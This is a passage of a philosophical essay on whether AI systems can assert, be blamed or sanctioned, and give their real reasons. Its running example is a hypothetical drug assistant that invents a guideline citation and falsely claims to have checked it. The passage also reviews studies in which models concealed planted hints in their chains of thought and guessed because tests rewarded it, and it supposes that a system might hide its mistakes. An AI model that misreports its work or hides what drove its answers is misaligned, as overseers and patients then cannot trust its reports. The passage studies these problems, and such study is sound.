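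### Authors and cooperative speakers

Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) similarly argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT* that ChatGPT cannot assert anything or be an author, because it lacks the necessary mental states and cannot take responsibility for what its texts claim. In the same way, a snail whose trail in the sand looks like "I love you" has not declared love. On their account, an author writes intentionally, knows what she is writing about and uses her own words. Calling someone the author identifies who must explain and justify the text, who deserves praise for it and who is liable if it is libellous. It also affects how seriously readers take the text, since a declaration of war means more from a president than from a child.

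Some of their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They say that ChatGPT's processing carries no information about the outside world, so its sentence "some apples are red" does not depend on red apples at all. But the people who wrote its training texts had seen apples, and if no information about apples had reached the model through those texts, it would be hard to explain why the model is usually right about apples.

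They also mention that ChatGPT, when asked what it believes, replies that it has no beliefs. If it can't testify, though, this reply isn't testimony either. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found that such denials were almost completely missing from the vast body of text that language models learned from first, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used later. A model could have learned to make them from those dialogues whether or not it had beliefs.

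*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 forum essay, considers the issue from the reader's side. People who assert something in public stake some of their reputation on it, and readers can cross-examine them, compare their claims with other people's and watch their views change. The essay argues that text from a language model is not open to this kind of inquiry. That goes too far, since users can ask follow-up questions, but the model usually won't be available next month to answer for what it wrote today.

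One reader of the essay compared language models to players in a live role-playing game. The players don't speak for themselves, but in one game their characters worked together to solve a logic puzzle. People can therefore learn from words that nobody asserts, so machine output may be useful even if no one is asserting it.

Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models can't make assertions because they can't be cooperative speakers. The argument starts from Paul Grice's theory of conversation as a cooperative activity. Cooperative speakers have what Almotahari calls "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Someone who benefits from this respect ought to return it, or he is "mooching". But we don't owe language models this respect, so they must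 not have it for us and therefore can't be cooperative speakers. Only a speaker *able* to cooperate can make an assertion. A hostile witness who wants to be as unhelpful as possible still makes assertions, because he could cooperate if he chose.

Almotahari is replying partly to Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. He thinks it is inadequate to answer that the computer has no beliefs or intentions, because a defender of AI assertion can call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and say that passengers learn from it in the same way as from an employee's. He wants to show that they don't, and he thinks cooperation explains the difference.

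Almotahari's weakest claim is that language models lack discursive respect. Taken at face value, the definition fits an assistant that asks what the pharmacist needs to know and adjusts its answer. He would say that real discursive respect gives whoever has it a moral claim to respect in return, and that language models have no such claim. But anyone unsure whether assistants have discursive respect should be equally unsure whether they have that moral claim.

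### Meaning without a speaker

Sparrow and Flenady say that machines' outputs have no conceptual content at all, which is a stronger claim than that machines don't assert things. Cappelen and Dever disagree. They recommend "anthropocentric abstraction", which means removing from a theory of human speakers whatever belongs only to humans. For assertion, they list proposed rules, such as asserting only what is true, what one has warrant for or what one knows, and suggest investigating which of them a machine learning system could follow. The assistant's false reply to the pharmacist breaks the first rule, but only if that rule applies to the assistant. Rules about what a speaker believes raise again the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever also warn that their approach assumes that such rules define assertion, which some philosophers deny.

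Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about meaning, the assistant may not have asserted anything. The pharmacist understood its reply, just as drivers understand a sign that warns of ice. The reply could be meaningful, and about the right drugs, without anyone having put it forward as true. One can therefore agree with Cappelen and Dever about meaning and with Sparrow and Flenady about testimony. This seems better than saying that the reply had no meaning until a person vouched for it.

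Freiman introduces a new category, AI-testimony. According to Bell, he defines it as output that states a proposition or lets someone infer one, that no human was directly involved in producing, and that people experience as similar to human testimony. He doesn't claim that it is testimony in the ordinary sense. Bell's counterexample is a student who has several chatbots each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Freiman's definition might exclude the essay because the student chose it. The definition also depends on how people experience the output, so the same sentence could be AI-testimony for a pharmacist but not for an engineer who reads it in a log.

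Bell mainly objects that a new category doesn't help anyone decide when to believe what an AI system says. He suggests using a human testifier as a model of the system, as scientists use one thing to model another. Following the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, he requires that the two share the features that matter to the question being asked, and that no known difference between them undermines the comparison.

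A hospital choosing between two drug assistants can compare them the way a layperson would compare two human experts, by looking at their track records, at signs of bias and at whether other experts agree with them. None of this depends on whether the assistants have intentions. But if both assistants are built on the same language model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, as it would be for two doctors who learned from the same bad textbook.

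But the method doesn't work for accountability. Bell's own list of differences includes sincerity, personal relationships, vulnerability to the consequences of a mistake, and being a genuine object of disappointment or resentment. These differences matter a great deal when a nurse wants to know who owes her an answer, even though they hardly matter when the hospital compares error rates.

### Taking back the standing of a witness

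Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people already treat AI systems as testifiers and stop doing so when it becomes inconvenient. People argue with chatbots, cite them and accept their corrections. If a chatbot says the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, nobody objects that it is "just saying that". But if it says it finds a problem interesting, people dismiss the statement without considering whether it might be true. Petruzella admits that people take some of a system's reports about its own state seriously, such as expressions of uncertainty, but finds it suspicious that they stop believing it where doing so might create moral obligations towards it.

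He claims only that these statements deserve the same kind of evaluation as others, not that they are true. Sparrow and Flenady could satisfy him by treating all output as instrument readings.

It is often reasonable to trust a source on one subject but not another, as we trust a barometer about air pressure but not about the time. Petruzella replies that people reject AI reports about feelings as a category, in advance, rather than because of a poor track record. A better reason to treat a model's statements about history and about feelings differently is that they have different origins. What a model writes about the Battle of Hastings derives from the work of historians who studied it, while what it writes about enjoying a problem derives from humans who described their own enjoyment.

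Petruzella replies to this objection that we also accept people's reports of their feelings without any outside check. He adds that we trust AI systems about history because we can check what they say, and he challenges sceptics to specify what evidence would change their minds about feelings. Šekrst's work suggests an answer. She identifies two conditions that determine whether a self-report can be evidence for what it claims to report: the model's words must refer to a state of its own (reference), and that state must cause the model to produce them (causation). Researchers can investigate whether a report meets these conditions, although it would be harder to show that the state is a *feeling*.

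People often accept a chatbot's statement that it has no feelings but attribute the opposite statement to its training. Petruzella is clearly right that this is a double standard, because training could have produced either statement. More ordinary reports call for the same caution. If the assistant tells the pharmacist "I checked the guideline", that is evidence of a check only if a search of the guideline led to the sentence. The hospital can check the logs for such a search.

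## Whether an AI system can be blamed or sanctioned

If the hospital's logs contain no search, the assistant's claim to have checked the guideline was false. The ward can complain, the hospital can restrict the assistant to simpler questions, and the developer can retrain it. People who treat the pharmacist in these ways are usually holding her to account. Kun thinks accountability requires a sanction, so we need to know whether any of these responses is still a sanction when the target is software.

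### What it takes to sanction a speaker

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it interacts with can sanction it. The outputs of a language model that has only learned to predict text don't have this function. If developers then fine-tune the model to give correct answers, its outputs may have it, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction the model.

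Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain what Butlin and Viebahn mean by this. People can sanction a speaker if:

- they keep track of how credible the speaker is;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can easily keep track of an AI system's credibility. For example, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial products that look up documents before they answer. A product gets one point for each correct answer, gets nothing for declining and loses four points for each wrong answer. The researchers did not tell the providers about the scoring.

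Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots might be sensitive to this tracking, because human ratings shape a model during fine-tuning. But this sensitivity is rather thin. If a nurse quietly stops consulting the assistant, the model will not change unless the developer collects data about her behaviour and trains on it, whereas a human colleague would probably notice within days.

Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the remaining condition. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. The thermometer records these complaints and, after enough of them, cleans and recalibrates itself. It seems implausible that pressing the button sanctions the thermometer, because nothing bad has happened to it. Butlin and Viebahn have no full theory of what it takes to have interests, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about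 some feature of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about such things.

Williams and Bayne reply that losing credibility isn't clearly bad for toddlers either, even though toddlers are learning to make assertions. They call both toddlers and chatbots "proto-asserters" because they have only some of the features of assertion, or have them only partially. A thermometer doesn't qualify, since it can't defend a reading or switch from stating facts to telling a story.

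This is a reasonable way to think about assertion, which involves many abilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can sanction a chatbot. The ability to defend a claim doesn't give a system anything to lose when people stop listening to it. The toddler example does show that people can uphold epistemic norms without sanctions. When a carer says "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros", the child can learn from the correction without losing anything.

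### Companies have no feelings either

The hospital can sanction the company that sold it the assistant, even though a company has no feelings. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, borrow an example from Scanlon in which people stop trusting a ferry company after a fatal accident and the authorities revoke its licence. They add a real case in which a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a Munich stadium during a Euro 2020 football match and injured two spectators. Donors could have responded by sending Greenpeace critical emails or giving it less money for a while.

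If only something with feelings can have interests, then nobody can sanction a company itself. Cancelling the hospital's contract would at most sanction the vendor's owners and staff. The same would be true of an AI system, since those same people would suffer if customers abandoned it.

A company has interests of its own in a practical sense. It pursues goals such as winning contracts and staying solvent, which are harder to achieve if it loses credibility, and it can spend money now to avoid that loss. A fine reduces its assets even if every manager who made the mistake has left. Butlin and Viebahn's suggestion that a system might "care" about something could cover such interests, if caring doesn't require feeling.

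The drug assistant doesn't have interests even in this practical sense. It owns nothing, and when the hospital cancels the contract, the vendor loses the revenue. The risk of losing the contract doesn't make the assistant's next answer more careful.

Altehenger and Menges see a closer parallel between AI systems and organisations such as Greenpeace. They imagine an AI system that directs donations to a very inefficient programme. Its users rely on it less, give it negative feedback and look for an alternative, much as Greenpeace's donors might. They argue that the fact that Greenpeace is made up of human beings makes no difference, because people also change their relationships with pets that misbehave.

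They are right that being made of people is not in itself what matters about an organisation. But Greenpeace can read the emails, connect them with the parachute stunt and decide against another one. The donation system would need a similar way for criticism to affect its decisions. An organisation can lack this too. A shell company with no staff or assets, for example, is very hard to sanction, even though it exists in law.

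### Whether training is a sanction

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make things up partly because the tests that developers use reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Many school exams work the same way, but outside school, people who make up facts soon embarrass themselves.

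Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that makes guessing costly. The instructions state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is greater than zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain, but with a 90 per cent chance it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer. (The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) For a drug combination that might cause a fatal bleed, a hospital could set the threshold at 0.99, making a wrong answer cost 99 points.

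The proposal concerns tests, but developers can also use such rules as rewards in training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does so with an equivalent rule on a different scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85. In another version, the model states its confidence along with its answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward

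v − (c − v)²,

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 scores −0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.2 scores only −0.04. For a given answer, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

This has much in common with reproof. A supervisor who tells the pharmacist to say "I don't know" when she isn't sure is trying to instil the same habit. Both respond to a failure to meet a standard of evidence, and both can lead to better answers.

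But the rules reward lucky guesses. Under Kalai's rule, a model that guesses correctly gets its point, whereas a supervisor can reprimand the pharmacist for a guess that turns out to be right. Guessing loses points on average, which is enough for training, but the score for a single answer doesn't show whether the model had any basis for it. The rule also gives a model a reason to abstain without teaching it when to do so. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, it doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. A supervisor, by contrast, can show the pharmacist which signs of uncertainty she missed.

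It is also doubtful that the three points are a loss for the model. If the developer adds 3 to every score, a correct answer earns 4 points, abstaining earns 3 and a wrong answer earns 0. The penalty has disappeared, but answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining in exactly the same cases. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier system, TruthRL, which used a fixed penalty and a training method called GRPO. GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average for other answers to the same question, so adding 3 to all of them would leave the training unchanged. Whether a wrong answer counts as punished or unrewarded depends on where the developer puts zero. Employees may care whether they have paid a fine or missed a bonus, because they had a salary and expectations beforehand, but the model has nothing comparable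 from which points could be taken.

Finally, training doesn't work through awareness, whereas a sanction in Kauppinen's sense does. Training changes the numbers inside the model directly, whether or not anything in the model represents the change as a response to a mistake. If the hospital gave the pharmacist a pill that made her more cautious, her advice might improve, but the pill wouldn't be a sanction. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, similarly holds that chatbots adapt to what users write but can't reflect on the norms they follow and change course as a result.

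Stating the rule in the prompt is closer to holding a model to a norm, because the model can use the rule to decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated partly because students would complain about a penalty they hadn't been told about. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes tests of whether models follow such rules. In one, the researchers tell the model how likely a proposed answer is to be correct, state the rule, and ask whether it will give the answer or abstain. This tests whether the model follows the rule without relying on its ability to estimate its own chances of being right. A model that consistently passed would be guided by a norm about evidence, even though nobody would deduct points in ordinary use.

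### What blame would achieve

Altehenger and Menges argue that there is some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They mean systems that represent the world, have goals and act on both. To make their case, they ask what blame does for people and whether it can still do that when the target is an AI system.

They don't think it can provide retribution, which requires harming the guilty. They doubt that blame causes current systems pain or frustrates their desires, so on this point they agree with Butlin and Viebahn. (They also think that retribution has no value in itself, even when the guilty party is human.)

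Blame can also change behaviour. A system could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would decide whether to reprogram it, or it could learn from them directly. Altehenger and Menges note that a well-designed system would not respond by blaming someone else, as some people do.

Blame can also start a conversation about what went wrong. Current systems arguably can't take a full part in one, because they can't explain or justify their decisions. But people can learn from discussing wrongs even when the wrongdoer can't take part, as they do with slaveholders who died long ago. Similarly, pedestrians can condemn a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed before other people's safety. This lets them stand up for themselves and show bystanders what standards they hold, even if the car understands nothing.

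The last function Altehenger and Menges discuss is managing relationships. They take an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which the butler Stevens plans the work of the household staff. If Stevens became careless, his employer could give the job to someone else. If an AI system had the job and began neglecting it to search the internet for bargains, its users could stop relying on it and order a new one.

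A nurse might write to her colleagues that the assistant has invented another citation and that they should check everything it tells them. She would be protesting against the mistake, reminding everyone of the standard and changing how much they rely on the software, but she could do all this equally well by describing the invented citation as a software fault. Protest and discussion don't require anything of their target, so they would also work for a lift that keeps trapping people. Ordering a new planning system is much like replacing a broken dishwasher. The argument shows that it is useful to complain about AI systems, but it gives little reason to call the complaints blame.

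Altehenger and Menges recognise that blaming a system may let the real culprit, such as its designer, escape blame. They reply that this may sometimes be a decisive reason not to blame the system, that sometimes no person is at fault, and that people may need to show solidarity with a victim before anyone has found the culprit. The point about solidarity is the weakest, since people can tell a victim that what happened was unacceptable without first deciding who or what to blame.

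### Ruthless taxis and careless assistants

Blame may be useful even when it is not deserved. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some systems are blameworthy in the attributability sense, meaning that what they do can reflect badly on them.

Suppose Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, comes across a man lying in a narrow lane at night. Nobody is watching and turning back would take time, so Travis runs him over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is profit, does the same for the same reasons. Travis's act shows that he is ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber's act shows that Tesber is ruthless too.

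They rely on a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, which says that people are blameworthy for an act if it is explained by their desire for something bad, or by their lack of a desire for something good. The desires must be for things wanted for their own sake. Applying the theory to Tesber takes three steps:

1. **Tesber can have desires.** On a common view, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do what it calculates will bring profit. On another view, a desire is a feature of a learning system that responds to rewards, and many AI systems learn that way. Some philosophers think desires are dispositions to have feelings, and on that view it remains an open question whether Tesber has any.
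2. **It lacks a desire to avoid killing people.** This follows from the description of the case.
3. **The lack of that desire explains what it did.** A missing cause explains something only if it could fairly easily have been present. Crops may fail because the rains didn't arrive, but nobody would say that they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to Earth. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people. Toddlers and dogs could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so the theory doesn't blame them for lacking it.

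The last step makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend partly on what its programmers could easily have done, which looks like a better reason to blame the programmers than to blame Tesber. Altehenger and colleagues say their view allows blaming both.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a robot resembles a manipulated person, because engineers gave it its goals and values. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him that way. His history might make it unfair to punish him, but it wouldn't change what his conduct shows about his character. This is a good reply if attributability is the only kind of responsibility at issue.

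Applied to beliefs and advice, their view implies that the false citation would reflect badly on the assistant if it came from a lack of concern for the truth. That might be so if the assistant didn't know what the guideline said and guessed because training had rewarded guessing. But Kalai and colleagues also show that models make mistakes for other reasons. Even from error-free training text, a model can't reliably learn facts that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. An assistant that was highly confident of its false citation may be no more careless than a pharmacist who misremembers a page. To call it careless, researchers would need evidence that it had little confidence in the citation and gave it anyway.

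### Remorse and punishment

Sparrow sets a stricter requirement. He thinks something can be held responsible only if it could conceivably feel remorse or undergo punishment. Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that AI systems meet this requirement. They classify Sparrow's work on autonomous weapons as mainly about deserved punishment, and they accept that attributability alone doesn't justify punishing anything. So someone could call Tesber ruthless and still agree with Sparrow that punishing it would make no sense.

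Sparrow could reply that calling Tesber ruthless only vividly describes how it behaves, as when people call a stretch of sea treacherous. Altehenger and colleagues can answer that the sea, unlike Tesber, has no goals and weighs nothing against anything else. But their answer is about what Tesber is like, and it doesn't give us a way to hold Tesber to account.

Remorse seems too much to ask for where the failing is purely epistemic. The friends of Speculative Sam, who predicted a war on no evidence, would be satisfied if he admitted that he had been guessing and took more care next time. A less demanding version of Sparrow's requirement, that the response must be able to matter to whoever receives it, is more plausible. The assistant can apologise at once, but an apology is easy to generate. Sam's friends would judge whether he meant his admission by what he said the following week, but it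 is unclear what the hospital should look at to judge the assistant.

### Which thing would bear the sanction

A hospital may be running a hundred conversations at once on copies of the same model. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one copy may invent a citation while the others answer the same question correctly. The model's error rate on that question is then 1 per cent, but it is hard to say what should be rebuked for the mistake. The conversation that produced it will probably have ended before anyone reads the complaint, and the same model also gave the ninety-nine correct answers. This is rarely a problem with people. A pharmacist, for example, would not be rebuked for an error her identical twin made.

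The same difficulty affects more drastic responses. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi reproduced a reporter's notes from July 2026, which record Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that a "rogue model has been deactivated permanently". This could mean that OpenAI stopped the running copies, or that it also deleted the stored model so that no more copies could be started from it. If a closely related model trained from the same starting point stays in use, it's unclear whether the model that broke the norm is gone. This matters for a sanction, which has to reach whatever broke the norm, but it matters little for preventing further harm, because OpenAI can stop whatever is dangerous.

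Updates can also make it unclear whether the system that made the mistakes still exists. If the developer retrains the assistant and it stops inventing citations, it is hard to see what would decide whether it is the same assistant, now improved, or a new one. By contrast, a pharmacist who improves after a disciplinary hearing remembers what she did and keeps the same registration. The vendor could also put an entirely different model behind the same product name, and nurses would then distrust the new model for mistakes it never made. Or the vendor could keep the model and change the name, and the bad reputation would disappear.

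An assistant may also have no memory of the error it is blamed for. If a nurse tells it that it gave her a false citation yesterday, but it has no record of that conversation, she is like someone telling a temporary pharmacist about a predecessor's mistake. The pharmacist can take more care as a result, but it would be odd for him to feel guilty. If the product keeps notes between conversations, the notes and whichever model reads them together carry the history.

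Companies also change their staff, methods and sometimes names, but a registered company is a legal person and keeps its debts and contracts through these changes. There is no similar convention for deciding whether "the assistant" is a conversation, a stored model or a product.

### If systems had interests or a lasting identity

A hospital could create part of such a convention itself. It could give an assistant a permanent identity and a record of its errors, let the assistant consult the record, and use the record to decide which questions the assistant may answer. Altehenger and Menges report a proposal by the philosopher Christian List that would go further by providing assets, guarantees or insurance from which an AI system or its legal representative could pay fines and compensation.

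Under these arrangements, people could track the assistant's credibility over time, and the assistant could respond to the record. Whether it had anything to lose would depend on how it used that record. If it pursued goals over months and planned its work to keep the permissions those goals required, it would resemble a company that protects its licence. Just as insuring a lift doesn't give the lift interests, a fund that pays out automatically after each mistake would compensate patients without giving the assistant interests.

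If AI systems were conscious, losing credibility might be bad for them in the way it is for people. That would remove an important part of Altehenger and Menges's case. They say an ordinary reason not to blame those who don't deserve it is that blame hurts, and that this reason doesn't seem to apply to AI systems. If blame could hurt an AI system, it would matter whether the system deserved it, and retraining every copy because of one copy's error might be unfair to the rest. A conscious system with no lasting memory would be especially badly off, because the sanction could hurt it without teaching it anything it would later remember.

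A system that cared about its credibility might also hide its mistakes. The current assistant gains nothing by hiding that it never searched the guideline, unless its training happened to reward concealment. An assistant that could lose its permissions would have a motive to hide the omission, as the pharmacist does.

### How people divide blame between humans and machines

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants in total. Participants read short stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously and contributed to a harmful outcome. Some of these agents had broken a norm and others had not.

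In the first two studies, participants put more blame on agents that had broken a norm, and the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. The third study also found that blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less, whichever of them was human. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as acting autonomously.

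With an average of about 210 participants each, the studies could have missed a small difference. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Dietvorst's experiments on algorithm aversion, because blame for a past mistake is different from confidence in the next forecast. Someone could blame a human and a machine equally but still rely only on the human for the next forecast.

The finding that blaming one agent reduces blame for the other gives some support to the worry that blaming AI systems lets people escape accountability. If the hospital's report on the drug error focuses on the assistant's invented citation, readers may blame the pharmacist less, even though she didn't open the guideline. The studies are less informative about developers and vendors, because the two agents who could be blamed in the stories were both involved in the events.

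Study participants' judgements can show that people are willing to blame machines, and under what conditions. This helps anyone who has to predict how a jury or hospital staff will react. The judgements can't show that a machine deserves blame, because people may be mistaken about what it is like, and many get angry even at ordinary objects such as printers. It is also uncertain what participants mean when they blame a machine. They may mean that it was defective, or that its manufacturer was at fault.

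All the stories involved harm, so they don't show how people respond to bad reasoning alone. An experiment on epistemic blame could use a false citation that hurts nobody and ask participants separately whether they would trust the source less, whether it owes them an explanation, and who or what should provide one.

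## Whether an AI system can give the reasons behind its answers

When the pharmacist discovers that the guideline never mentions the combination, she may type "Why did you say it was safe?" into the assistant. She will probably get a fluent reply within seconds. It could contain any of the following:

- a cause, which is whatever made the assistant produce that output;
- a justification, which is anything that supports the claim, no matter who finds it or when;
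- a motivating reason, which is a consideration that the speaker took to support the claim and that led her to make it.

A person's motivating reason for a claim can also differ from the claim's causes and from the evidence that would justify it. The pharmacist told the ward that the drugs were safe because the assistant had cited the guideline, so the citation was her motivating reason. Tiredness may have been one of the causes, but she didn't treat it as evidence about the drugs. Suppose that a trial she has never heard of found no interaction. The trial would justify her claim, but she would be lying if she told a tribunal that she had relied on it, even if everything she said about the trial was true.

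The assistant might reply that different enzymes break down the two drugs, so neither affects the level of the other. That may be correct, and it gives the claim some support. But the assistant may have written "safe" only because she asked, "These two are fine together, aren't they?" If a neutral question would have got a different answer, her wording was a cause that the reply left out. It is disputed whether an assistant ever settles a question for reasons, but the point about enzymes can't have been its motivating reason if it had no influence on the original answer.

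Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, describe a real exchange in which a user asked a chatbot for links to its sources and it said it couldn't give any. When the user asked why, it mentioned copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse the sources. The user objected that this made no sense. The chatbot then replied that its training data contained no web addresses, that it had instructions not to give direct links, and that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy. Copyright might justify such a policy, but the chatbot had presented it as the explanation without evidence that it was. The later reply sounds more candid, but the user couldn't tell from the text whether it was more accurate.

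When deciding about the current patient, the pharmacist mainly needs a justification she can check. She also needs to know how the assistant reached this answer so that she can decide whether to rely on its next one.

### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning includes the real cause of its answer only if they already know that cause. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mentioned them in their chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training taught models to exploit the hints, they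 mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports these figures and extends the test to twelve models with public weights, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted an answer as influenced if the model switched to the one the hint pointed to. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought presented the hint as something the answer depended on. It found that this was so for 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and model size predicted it only weakly.

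Young also scored the same answers by searching for keywords and asking three other models about any answer where the search found nothing. That method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, but the two methods disagreed much more about some hints than others:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
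| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the keyword search counts any mention of him. A model can note that a professor favours B, write a page of chemistry and conclude that the answer is B, without admitting that his opinion decided its choice. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but even the more generous method finds that about one in six influenced answers doesn't mention the hint.

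The results also don't show that models became more likely to disclose what influenced their answers between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. But they may have left it out simply because the instructions asked them to select exactly one answer, and a reply that just names an option can't include reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer doesn't learn about the hint.

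A sensible person might openly cite most of these hints, since a professor's opinion and an answer key are both evidence. It would be more worrying if models didn't mention influences that can't support an answer at all, such as the answer's position in the list. Young also tested this by reordering the options, but that changed only 186 answers, and the judges couldn't score these from the text.

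Models may also disclose some influences on their answers more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 was tested on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, an assistant's explanations will be least complete when its answers are right, when people are also unlikely to investigate.

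Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't reproduce the model's internal computation. That seems right. If the hospital finds "the user seems to want a yes" in the assistant's chain of thought, it has learned something important. But if it finds only reasoning about enzymes, it can't conclude that nothing else influenced the answer.

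### What would have changed the answer?

The pharmacist could ask the assistant what change to the case would have changed its answer, since its reply would be easier to check. If it replies that it would have called the combination unsafe for a patient with kidney failure, she can start a new conversation and ask the same question with kidney failure added.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families in this way. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, or whether one sentence followed from another, and then had to edit the input as little as possible to change their own answer. Larger models were substantially more likely to produce an edit that changed the answer. The researchers conclude that such explanations can be useful evidence about a model's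 decisions, but that people should test them rather than assume they are reliable.

Ordinary explanations also seem to help people predict what a model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who had read a model's explanation predicted its answers to altered versions of a question better. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the question.

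Passing these tests shows that an explanation fits a pattern in the model's behaviour, but not that the model has a special way of knowing about that pattern. A colleague who has watched the pharmacist for years could also predict what would change her mind. This hardly matters for the hospital, because if the assistant correctly says that kidney failure would change its answer, the nurse knows to mention it.

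### Citations and stated confidence

A citation gives a justification that someone else can check. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, lists several existing tests of whether the sources a system cites support its claims. The drug assistant's answer to the pharmacist's question would have failed any of these tests.

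A system can still pass by choosing its answer first and then looking for a passage that agrees with it. This is harmless if all the evidence agrees. But if one of five trials found serious bleeding, a search for supporting evidence may return only the other four, and every citation will be accurate. The missing trial would mislead the pharmacist, so she needs to know how the assistant searched as well as whether its quotations are genuine.

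People can also check a system's stated confidence against its record. A system is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. If it gives 200 answers with that confidence and 150 (75 per cent) are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident and often misjudge the limits of their knowledge, though the studies they cite date from 2020 to 2023. Young cites one of the same studies as evidence that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Both findings could be true, because a model could be better at judging which of its answers are more likely to be correct than at estimating how likely each one is.

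Stated confidence can be well calibrated and still not be useful. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time could state 80 per cent confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the pharmacist would have no idea which answers to check. She also asked for the reason behind the answer, and a percentage only shows how sure the assistant is.

### Confessions without a penalty

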